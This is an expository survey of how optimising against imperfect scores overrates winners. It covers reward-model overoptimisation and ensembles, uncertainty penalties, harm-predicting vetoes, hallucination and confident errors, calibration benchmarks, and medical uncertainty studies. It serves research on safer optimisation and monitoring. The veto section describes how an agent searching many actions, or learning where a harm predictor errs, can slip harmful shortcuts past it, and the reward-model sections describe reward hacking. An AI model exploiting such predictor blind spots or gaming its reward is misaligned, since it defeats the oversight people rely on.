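Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, and each score is the candidate's true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent and standard normal, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of the winning score is error, and the winner's true value is about 2.3. Choosing by true value would give a candidate worth 3.24 on average.

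A test on randomly chosen candidates would not reveal this overrating, because their errors average zero. It appears only when the highest-scoring candidate is selected, and it grows with the number of candidates searched. With a million candidates, the winner scores about 6.9, of which 3.4 is error.

### When an uncertainty penalty helps

Researchers often try to correct for this by subtracting a multiple of each candidate's estimated uncertainty from its score. The correction works when some candidates have larger errors than others and the uncertainty estimates identify them. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 100 have errors with a standard deviation of 3. One of the 100 almost always has the highest score, which averages 7.9, but its true value averages only 0.8. If the program first subtracts each candidate's error variance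 (0.25 or 9) from its score, the top-scoring candidate almost always comes from the 900, and its true value averages 2.9.

The same penalty does not change the ranking in the first example, because all the errors there have the same variance, so every score falls by the same amount.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is a common estimate of the variance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each member's error into a part shared by all members and an individual part. Averaging reduces only the individual part, and disagreement measures only that part. In the first example, averaging five models with independent errors raises the winner's true value from 2.29 to 2.96. If half of each model's error variance is shared, averaging five models raises it only to 2.56, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to 2.65.

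Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone can't reveal the common part. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about quality.

### How true quality falls

Reward models are the best-studied case. Developers collect pairs of responses from a language model, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model to score the preferred response higher. They then use the scores either to select the best of n generated responses, which is called best-of-n sampling, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score higher.

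Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as optimisation against a learned score continues. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

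They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized and original distributions of responses. For best-of-n sampling this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed two formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

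Random error like that in the first example can't explain the fall, because in that example more search always raises the winner's true value, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far past the length at which extra length stops helping.

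The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. In these experiments the penalty didn't improve the gold score at any KL divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

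A reward model's training data also limits how much optimization it can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit by treating the true values of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and contains no information about any others. Assuming that any response can answer any prompt, the expected gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). A KL budget of K imposes a second limit, σ√(2K).

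Increasing the data from 100,000 to a million comparisons raises the first limit by only 9%, so it allows only slightly more optimization. The derivation may not apply to real reward models, because they generalize to new responses. But the predicted growth with √(log M) very closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons (R² of 97% to 99%).

### Ensembles of reward models

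In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with ensembles of five reward models. The five models shared a pretrained base and preference data, and differed only in the random seed for the last training stage. The researchers combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

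In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell when the ensemble used the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it fell with the mean when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced the fall, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it completely. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large to prevent the fall, and a penalty that large significantly lowered performance.

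In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, the top-scoring response differed more than half the time.

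These 25 models made it possible to test whether reward models with the same pretraining make the same errors. The response that one reward model scored highest also received high scores from models with the same pretraining, but significantly lower scores from models with different pretraining. This gap was just as clear for the largest reward models. Models with the same pretraining had started fine-tuning from the same internal features, so they tended to score the same responses wrongly.

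In best-of-n sampling on a summarization task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original language model. It preferred the chosen summaries in 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model selected them, 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared a pretrained base, and 90% for ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as more cautious ways of combining them.

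Pretraining the ensemble's reward models differently did not prevent errors that they had all learned from the preference data. About 8% of the responses in one dataset were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the model's responses were. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rated these changes as improvements, so their disagreement did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves responses away from the boundary between good and bad, where ensembles disagree, and into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

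The choice of judge also affects these results. The measured decline under reinforcement learning was larger when the judge was a language model that had never seen the preference data than when it was the larger reward model, which had trained on the same data as the ensembles. Coste and colleagues' more positive results also come from an artificial setting, where the gold model defines the truth.

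Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, optimizing its average approaches optimizing the average reward model that the training procedure would produce. Any bias the models share therefore remains. In their formula for the optimized model, a response's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/λ), where r is its reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Strong optimization, which corresponds to a small λ, therefore magnifies the bias. Overrating a response by one point multiplies this product by about 2.7 when λ is 1 and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

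Using models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgments of four language models from different families, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then declined, while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

### Uncertainty penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has clarified what the older rules assume. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three of Coste and colleagues' rules from one formula for a cautious reward:

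−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

E is the average over the plausible rewards r of a response. A large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the lowest plausible reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

The variance version can be far too cautious when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight members of an ensemble rate a response at 2 and the other two rate it at −2. With β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −1.6, while the variance version gives −3.9, lower than any member's rating. A small ensemble also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty.

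Afrin and Shihab compared such rules on 120 mathematics problems, using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each. The variance penalty selected a correct answer for 13 problems and the plain mean for 12. The test was unlikely to detect a modest benefit, because only 3% of the answers, which a small language model wrote, were correct.

Other researchers have replaced disagreement with measures of how unusual a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose features lie far from those of the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They subtract a multiple of this network's prediction error from the reward, because the error should be larger on unusual responses.

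The second network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It was also tested on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the accuracy of the answers the program selected from 512 candidates.

| Test | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
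| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the damage from searching with a poor reward model. But choosing the most typical response without the reward model worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Much of the benefit therefore came from ignoring a misleading score. In one example, the penalty moved a wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, apparently in part because the answer did not follow the required format. The penalty could demote a correct answer in an unusual style in the same way.

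Theoretical work has proved that more search does no harm with some sampling methods. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n sampling degrades when n is large, and give a cautious sampling method that doesn't. Yu and colleagues object that this method is too cautious, because it penalizes all unusual responses, even those the reward model is unlikely to misjudge. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for another variant and acknowledges the same practical drawback. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that caution matters most when a few responses have extremely high scores, since those are often the ones the reward model misjudges most.

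### Searching for actions that pass a veto

A predictor can also be used to veto actions, like the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. The effect of search then depends on how the agent ranks the actions that pass. Suppose 1% of candidate actions are harmful and the veto misses one harmful action in 1,000. A search through 100,000 candidates will then, on average, include 1,000 harmful actions, one of which the veto will miss.

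If its ranking is unrelated to harm, the agent still chooses a harmful action only about once in 100,000 decisions. But if harmful shortcuts achieve its goal better than any safe action, the agent chooses a harmful shortcut whenever at least one passes, which happens in 63% of searches.

A stricter threshold can compensate if the predictor's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Afrin and Shihab's analysis implies that the largest of K such errors exceeds σ√(2 log(K/δ)) with probability at most δ. Suppose σ is 0.5 for errors in the log-odds of harm, the designers tolerate a 1% probability of harm, and δ is 0.1%. The veto must then block every action whose predicted probability of harm is above 0.16% if the agent considers one candidate, 0.07% if it considers 1,000, and 0.04% if it considers a million.

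The bound also covers a search that reacts to earlier predictions, but only if the errors on each new candidate still meet these conditions given everything the search has found so far. An agent violates these conditions if it learns where the predictor underestimates harm. The reward-model experiments show how this can happen without any intent to deceive. An ensemble whose members share the error would give no reason to veto a harmful action, but a distance score might if the action is also unusual.

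Developers can look for such errors by labelling actions that the search selected, and retrain the predictor on those labels. For reward models, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The gain offsets only the losses that β describes, which come mainly from unfamiliar responses. It doesn't reduce the selection for random error, which occurs even on familiar responses.

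## Studies of language models that are confident and wrong

A language model first learns to predict text, and the best predictor of text reproduces what people commonly write, including their mistakes. Suppose 80% of the texts that answer a question give the same false answer and 20% give the true one. The Bayes-optimal predictor of text gives the false answer a probability of 80%. A model that gave the true answer a probability of 98% would have an average loss of 3.13 nats per text, compared with 0.50 for the Bayes-optimal predictor, so its regret would be 2.6 nats. If the task is instead to answer the question correctly, the Bayes-optimal predictor of text does worse than that model, with a regret of 1.6 nats, because it gives the true answer a probability of only 20%.

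An uncertainty score can accurately reflect how likely a piece of text is and still mislead readers about whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues try to separate predicting text from judging its truth with a data format that marks text as a record of what someone said.

### Why training and grading produce confident guesses

Hallucinations are plausible false statements produced by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that they arise even when the training text contains no errors. The proof turns a language model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Half of the classifier's test cases are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked at random.

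Suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than 10% of what the model generates. Now suppose it instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution. A calibrated model must then have put about that much probability on improbable statements. Nearly all of these are errors if errors far outnumber valid statements, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Combining the two cases gives

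model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. The model must therefore make errors wherever the data offer no pattern that separates true statements from false ones. For such arbitrary facts, the share that appears exactly once in the training data indicates how many never appeared at all. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from this first stage of training to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

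These errors sound confident, but the model may have given them low probability. An ideal reasoner who had never seen a person's birthday would spread its probability over all the dates, so repeated samples would nearly always differ. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for one author's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, even though they had told it to answer only if it knew. Sampling several answers exposes this kind of error, but is much less effective at exposing a common misconception, which the ideal text predictor in the first example repeats in 80% of its samples.

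Developers then refine the model, often guided by benchmarks that award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 50%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh those benchmarks.

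The usual scoring also rewards giving the same answer every time. Suppose a model correctly gives one answer a probability of 55% and another 45%. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it is right 50.5% of the time, but if it always gives the first answer, it is right 55% of the time. Training for this score therefore favours models whose samples agree, even when the evidence is almost evenly split.

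### Five signals for a single question

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. It gives "Sydney" four times, "It's Sydney" three times, "Canberra" (the correct answer) twice and "Melbourne" once.

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the words it wrote, combined over tokens (words and pieces of words). Here, the answer "Sydney" has a probability of about 40%. This understates the total probability the model gives to Sydney, because it leaves out other wordings of the same answer, such as "It's Sydney".

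Stated confidence is the number a model writes when a user asks how sure it is. In a variant called P(True), a program asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". Neither number has to match how much the model's sampled answers vary.

Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simple form that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, the score is

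−Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of samples in group k. Groups of seven, two and one give 0.80 nats, whereas treating the four wordings as different answers would give 1.28. The score is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if they all differ in meaning. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues (2024) showed that semantic entropy detects one subset of hallucinations, called confabulations, and also works on unseen questions. The score can be much weaker elsewhere. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.595, compared with 0.825 for a detector that combined it with 30 other features.

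Cross-model disagreement uses a second model. A program can compare the two models' answers, or it can show the second model the first one's answer and record the probability that the second model assigns to those words. If the second model gives "Sydney" a probability of 5%, the surprisal is −log 0.05, or 3.0 nats.

An activation classifier, or probe, uses the network's internal numbers, called activations. Developers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, record the activations at the end of each answer, and train a small classifier to separate the two groups. Unlike the other signals, this requires labelled errors.

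If all ten samples had been "Sydney", token probability and semantic entropy would have indicated near certainty. A second model could still reveal the error if it favoured Canberra, and so could a probe if the activations resembled those of earlier wrong answers. Stated confidence would help only if the model had learned to state low confidence in some answers it always repeats. If a falsehood dominates the training text of every model, and the people who labelled the probe's examples also believed it, all five signals are likely to miss it.

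### Errors that persist at high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions a model could answer. They tested versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 on factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They first selected questions the model answered correctly in repeated samples. Then they put each question after a short harmless text, such as a message from a child working on a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. Finally, they measured the model's certainty using token probability, the gap in probability between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy.

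Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, were more overconfident. After the child's message, about 20% of Mistral's errors had a token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had one above 0.9.

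The confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the TriviaQA questions that Llama got confidently wrong after either of two introductory texts, 27% were confident errors after both, compared with 4% for random selections of its errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap, ranging from 9% to 43%. A probe trained on these errors beat general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%. All these percentages are based on errors that the researchers deliberately provoked, so they don't indicate how often users encounter such errors.

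The model answers correctly when asked plainly, so rewording the question can expose such an error even if repeating the same prompt doesn't. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that persist when the prompt is repeated. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

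The table gives the AUROC for separating Llama-3.1-8B's right answers from each type of error on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last row combines a probe on Llama's activations with one on the activations of a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, as it processes Llama's answer.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 |
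| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe | 0.925 | 0.792 |
| Probe with second model | 0.941 | 0.866 |

Of the three signals that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it performed near or below chance on self-consistent ones. This nearly follows from the definition of self-consistent errors. If every error has zero entropy and 90% of right answers do too, the AUROC is 0.45. The measured AUROCs on these errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets.

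The probe's advantage shows that the activations contain information about errors that is missing from the samples. But when Tan and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.792 to 0.729, so some of what the probe had learned applied only to one kind of question.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode a user can switch on or off without changing the parameters. In all ten comparisons across models and datasets, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it rose from 65% to 77%.

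The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on. The share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right fell by a factor of 2.7, so majority voting was not measurably less useful overall even though the errors were more uniform. But that uniformity makes agreement between samples less informative on the questions the models still get wrong. Token probability couldn't replace agreement as a sign of correctness, because for the smaller model a high value predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

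Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how reliably agreement among a model's repeated answers indicates correctness on GPQA. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples gave the same option, that option was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, the error rates at that level of agreement were 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's samples agreed with one another most, but it was less accurate than Sonnet 4.6. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same answer, regardless of its position, on only 56% of the questions.

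### Repeats and variants in current models

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 current models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to calculate how often a model would fail a single try, how often it would fail four tries at the same prompt, and how often it would get a whole family right with four tries at each prompt.

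| Model | Fails a single try | Fails all four tries | Passes all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8% | 5.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2% | 14.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first two figures are nearly equal, so almost all its failures came from prompts it failed every time, and asking again would rarely have changed the result. For the other 17 models, the rate of failing all four tries was 52% to 71% of the rate of failing a single try. On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from prompts a model never got right and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

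These figures measure how reliably a model is right, not how confident it is. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, and they didn't report whether a model's wrong answers to the same prompt matched. If a model miscounts the mugs six times, semantic entropy would flag the error if the model gave six different numbers but miss it if the model gave the same number each time. The variants also don't test whether rewording exposes errors, because a variant may have a different correct answer. The rates apply to deliberately difficult prompts, since the team kept only those that at least one of several older models had failed.

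Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedge when they are right, so we can't tell from these figures whether hedging helps users find errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail. One would expect this from a system that has learned which answer usually follows such a question.

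### Stated confidence in 2026

A language model can learn to state confidence levels that match how often it is right, but current models differ widely in how well they do this. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90% or more for almost every answer. On one set of 123 such answers, its stated confidence averaged 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but 21 were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried.

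Larger models generally state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point. It scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort.

A model's stated confidence can also help rank harder tasks by how likely it is to succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. The model then gave each one a probability of success and attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714. A developer could use them to decide which problems to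 try first, but many failures would still rank above successes.

### Disagreement between different models

A second model helps catch an error only when it doesn't make the same one. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The overlap looks far larger in multiple-choice tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

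The two figures measure different things. Suppose one model is wrong on 100 questions, and a second is wrong on 15 of those and gives the same wrong answer on 10. The models agree on 67% of the questions they both get wrong, yet comparing their answers reveals 90 of the first model's 100 errors. Multiple-choice tests also raise the agreement because they offer only a few wrong options, some more tempting than others.

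Ding's data fall between these extremes. Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong, Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 and Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. By chance, they would have matched on about a third. If GPT-4.1 was as accurate here as in the main study, it got about half of the 46 questions wrong, and each Claude model repeated roughly a quarter to two fifths of those errors. Disagreement between the models would then have flagged most of GPT-4.1's errors, but an answer they agreed on could still have been wrong. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions, although the answer key may have been incorrect for some of those.

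Several studies have compared using a second model with repeated sampling or with the first model's own uncertainty. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses how unlikely the first model's answer is under a second model to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, this method scored 0.803 on a measure of how much of the accuracy gap between the weak and strong models it closed, compared with 0.546 for the first model's own entropy. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of second model matters. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised the probe's AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845, while adding Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.879.

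Majority voting uses the same disagreement less effectively. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but the majority was right only 84.3% of the time. The best single model did better, at 90.5%. As with ensembles of reward models, pooling doesn't remove an error that most members share.

This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree more often on their errors when they come from the same developer or when both are accurate. Current models still make errors on the same questions. On one spatial question in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed and 78 of the 108 answers were wrong, though the models did well on the other three prompts in the family.

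### Questions with more than one right answer

Most of these tests use questions with a single right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show that this makes uncertainty scores look better than they are. For such questions, the model's regret under log loss is −log of the probability it gives the right answer. A spread-out prediction gives no answer a high probability, so its regret must be high. A concentrated prediction may still be wrong, but Markov's inequality uses the average loss to limit how often. For example, if the average loss is 0.1 nats and the model gives a single answer more than 90% probability on half the questions, at most 9% of those confident answers can be wrong.

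Both arguments fail when several answers are right. A model asked to name one essential component of the fire triangle can correctly answer "heat", "fuel" or "oxygen". Tomov and colleagues estimated true distributions for such questions by counting how often the relevant facts occur together, and got 35%, 36% and 29% for these three answers. A model with exactly these probabilities has a high semantic entropy of 1.1 nats but no regret. A model that gives "heat" 98% and the others 1% each has an entropy of only 0.11 nats, but its regret is 1.9 nats.

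On two datasets of such questions, existing uncertainty scores did little better than chance at identifying regret. Ensembles have the same problem. If three models each assign 100% to a different component, their mutual information score reaches its maximum, even though their average is almost exactly right. Distinguishing this case from real ignorance requires other evidence, such as the pair predictions described earlier.

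The regret in these tests doesn't always harm users. Someone who wants one component of the fire triangle gets a correct answer from the model that always gives "heat". Always giving the same answer matters more for a question such as which medicine to take for type 2 diabetes, where several answers are reasonable and a user needs to know there are alternatives. The counts reflect how often facts appear together, so a popular falsehood could have a high count.

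*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when a question's wording is unclear, models tend to pick one interpretation and answer it with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong. When a question had several valid answers, however, correct responses received higher uncertainty scores. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a separate measure of ambiguity improves the prediction of errors, although the method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear.

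Simulated cases allow an exact comparison between a model's probabilities and the true ones. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that generate cases with known probabilities and describe each case in a short memo. One memo describes a technically sound paper of narrow interest, which has an 86.0% chance of acceptance under the program's rules. Each model receives example memos with their outcomes, then gives a probability for a new case. Of the 16 models tested with 25 examples, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest on credit risk and on detecting hidden messages between AI systems.

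Giving GPT-5.6 Luna 50 examples instead of none improved its performance on credit risk but raised its average regret on peer review from 0.199 to 0.411 nats. Based on the benchmark's figures, a program that ignored the memos and always gave the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would have had a regret of about 0.36 nats, which is lower than the model's regret with 50 examples.

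## Evidence from medicine, protein structure and scientific imaging

Outside artificial problems, nobody knows the best possible prediction for an input. Studies of real data instead compare the model's predictions with evidence such as patient outcomes or laboratory measurements. These studies can show whether an uncertainty score is high when the model is wrong, but only rarely whether a better prediction was possible.

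### Newborns in an adult intensive-care model

Several studies use MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained networks on 40,406 adult stays to predict from 44 clinical measurements whether the patient would die. Mutual information scores from an ensemble of five networks separated 4,490 other adults from 5,357 newborns with an AUROC of 0.738, and scores from Toure and Stephens's own Bayesian network reached 0.802. Another of their papers, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), reports an AUROC of 0.752 for an ensemble after each newborn's age was replaced with the adult average, so that the score couldn't rely on the most obvious difference between the groups.

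This AUROC doesn't use the hospital records of who died. Among the newborns, 1.1% died, compared with 8.4% of the adults. A model that predicted survival for every newborn would be right 98.9% of the time, so a detector that flagged every newborn would mostly flag correct predictions.

Newborns are also an unusually easy group to detect. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) used 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many American hospitals. They removed one group of patients at a time from the training data, with groups defined by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or admission type, and checked whether the scores distinguished that group from the patients used in training. Only the newborns, whose measurements differed most from the training data, stood out.

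The researchers also multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000, as a data-entry error might. Most scores then did much worse than chance at detecting the corrupted records, because the networks became more confident about them. This is expected from the theorem about ReLU networks far from their training data. Two methods that model the inputs directly detected the corruption.

### Uncertainty and diagnostic errors

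*Not Just How Much, But Where* also compares uncertainty with errors, using 39,970 photographs of the retina from three public collections. Each photograph's grade on a clinical scale of diabetic eye disease served as the correct answer. Of the 455 severe cases among 7,948 test images, a Bayesian network labelled 107 as healthy. Mutual information averaged 0.024 nats for these 107 images, slightly less than the 0.026 for severe cases the network graded correctly. The average for correctly graded healthy eyes was 0.012, so the score gave some warning, but it reflected disease more than error.

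According to Toure and Stephens's figures, the network missed about 655 of the 1,777 images that showed disease requiring treatment. If it abstained on the fifth of all images with the highest mutual information, an estimated 400 misses would remain. Abstention would therefore catch 39% of the misses, compared with 20% if the network abstained on a random fifth of the images.

The best score depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior. When the Bayesian network abstained on a fifth of the images, it missed 34% of the remaining treatable cases using mutual information and 40% using total entropy. The MC dropout network missed 46% using mutual information and 29% using total entropy. The training and test images came from the same collections, so these figures may not hold at a new clinic.

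A change of equipment can make an uncertainty score nearly useless even when the predictions keep some value. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* describes a model that recognizes hand gestures from electrical signals in the forearm. On 40 people from another dataset, whose electrode didn't target the same muscle, the model was more accurate than chance, but its uncertainty was near the maximum for everyone. A person's average uncertainty had almost no correlation with the model's performance on that person (0.047). Answering only the more certain half of the cases raised accuracy by just 2.6 percentage points.

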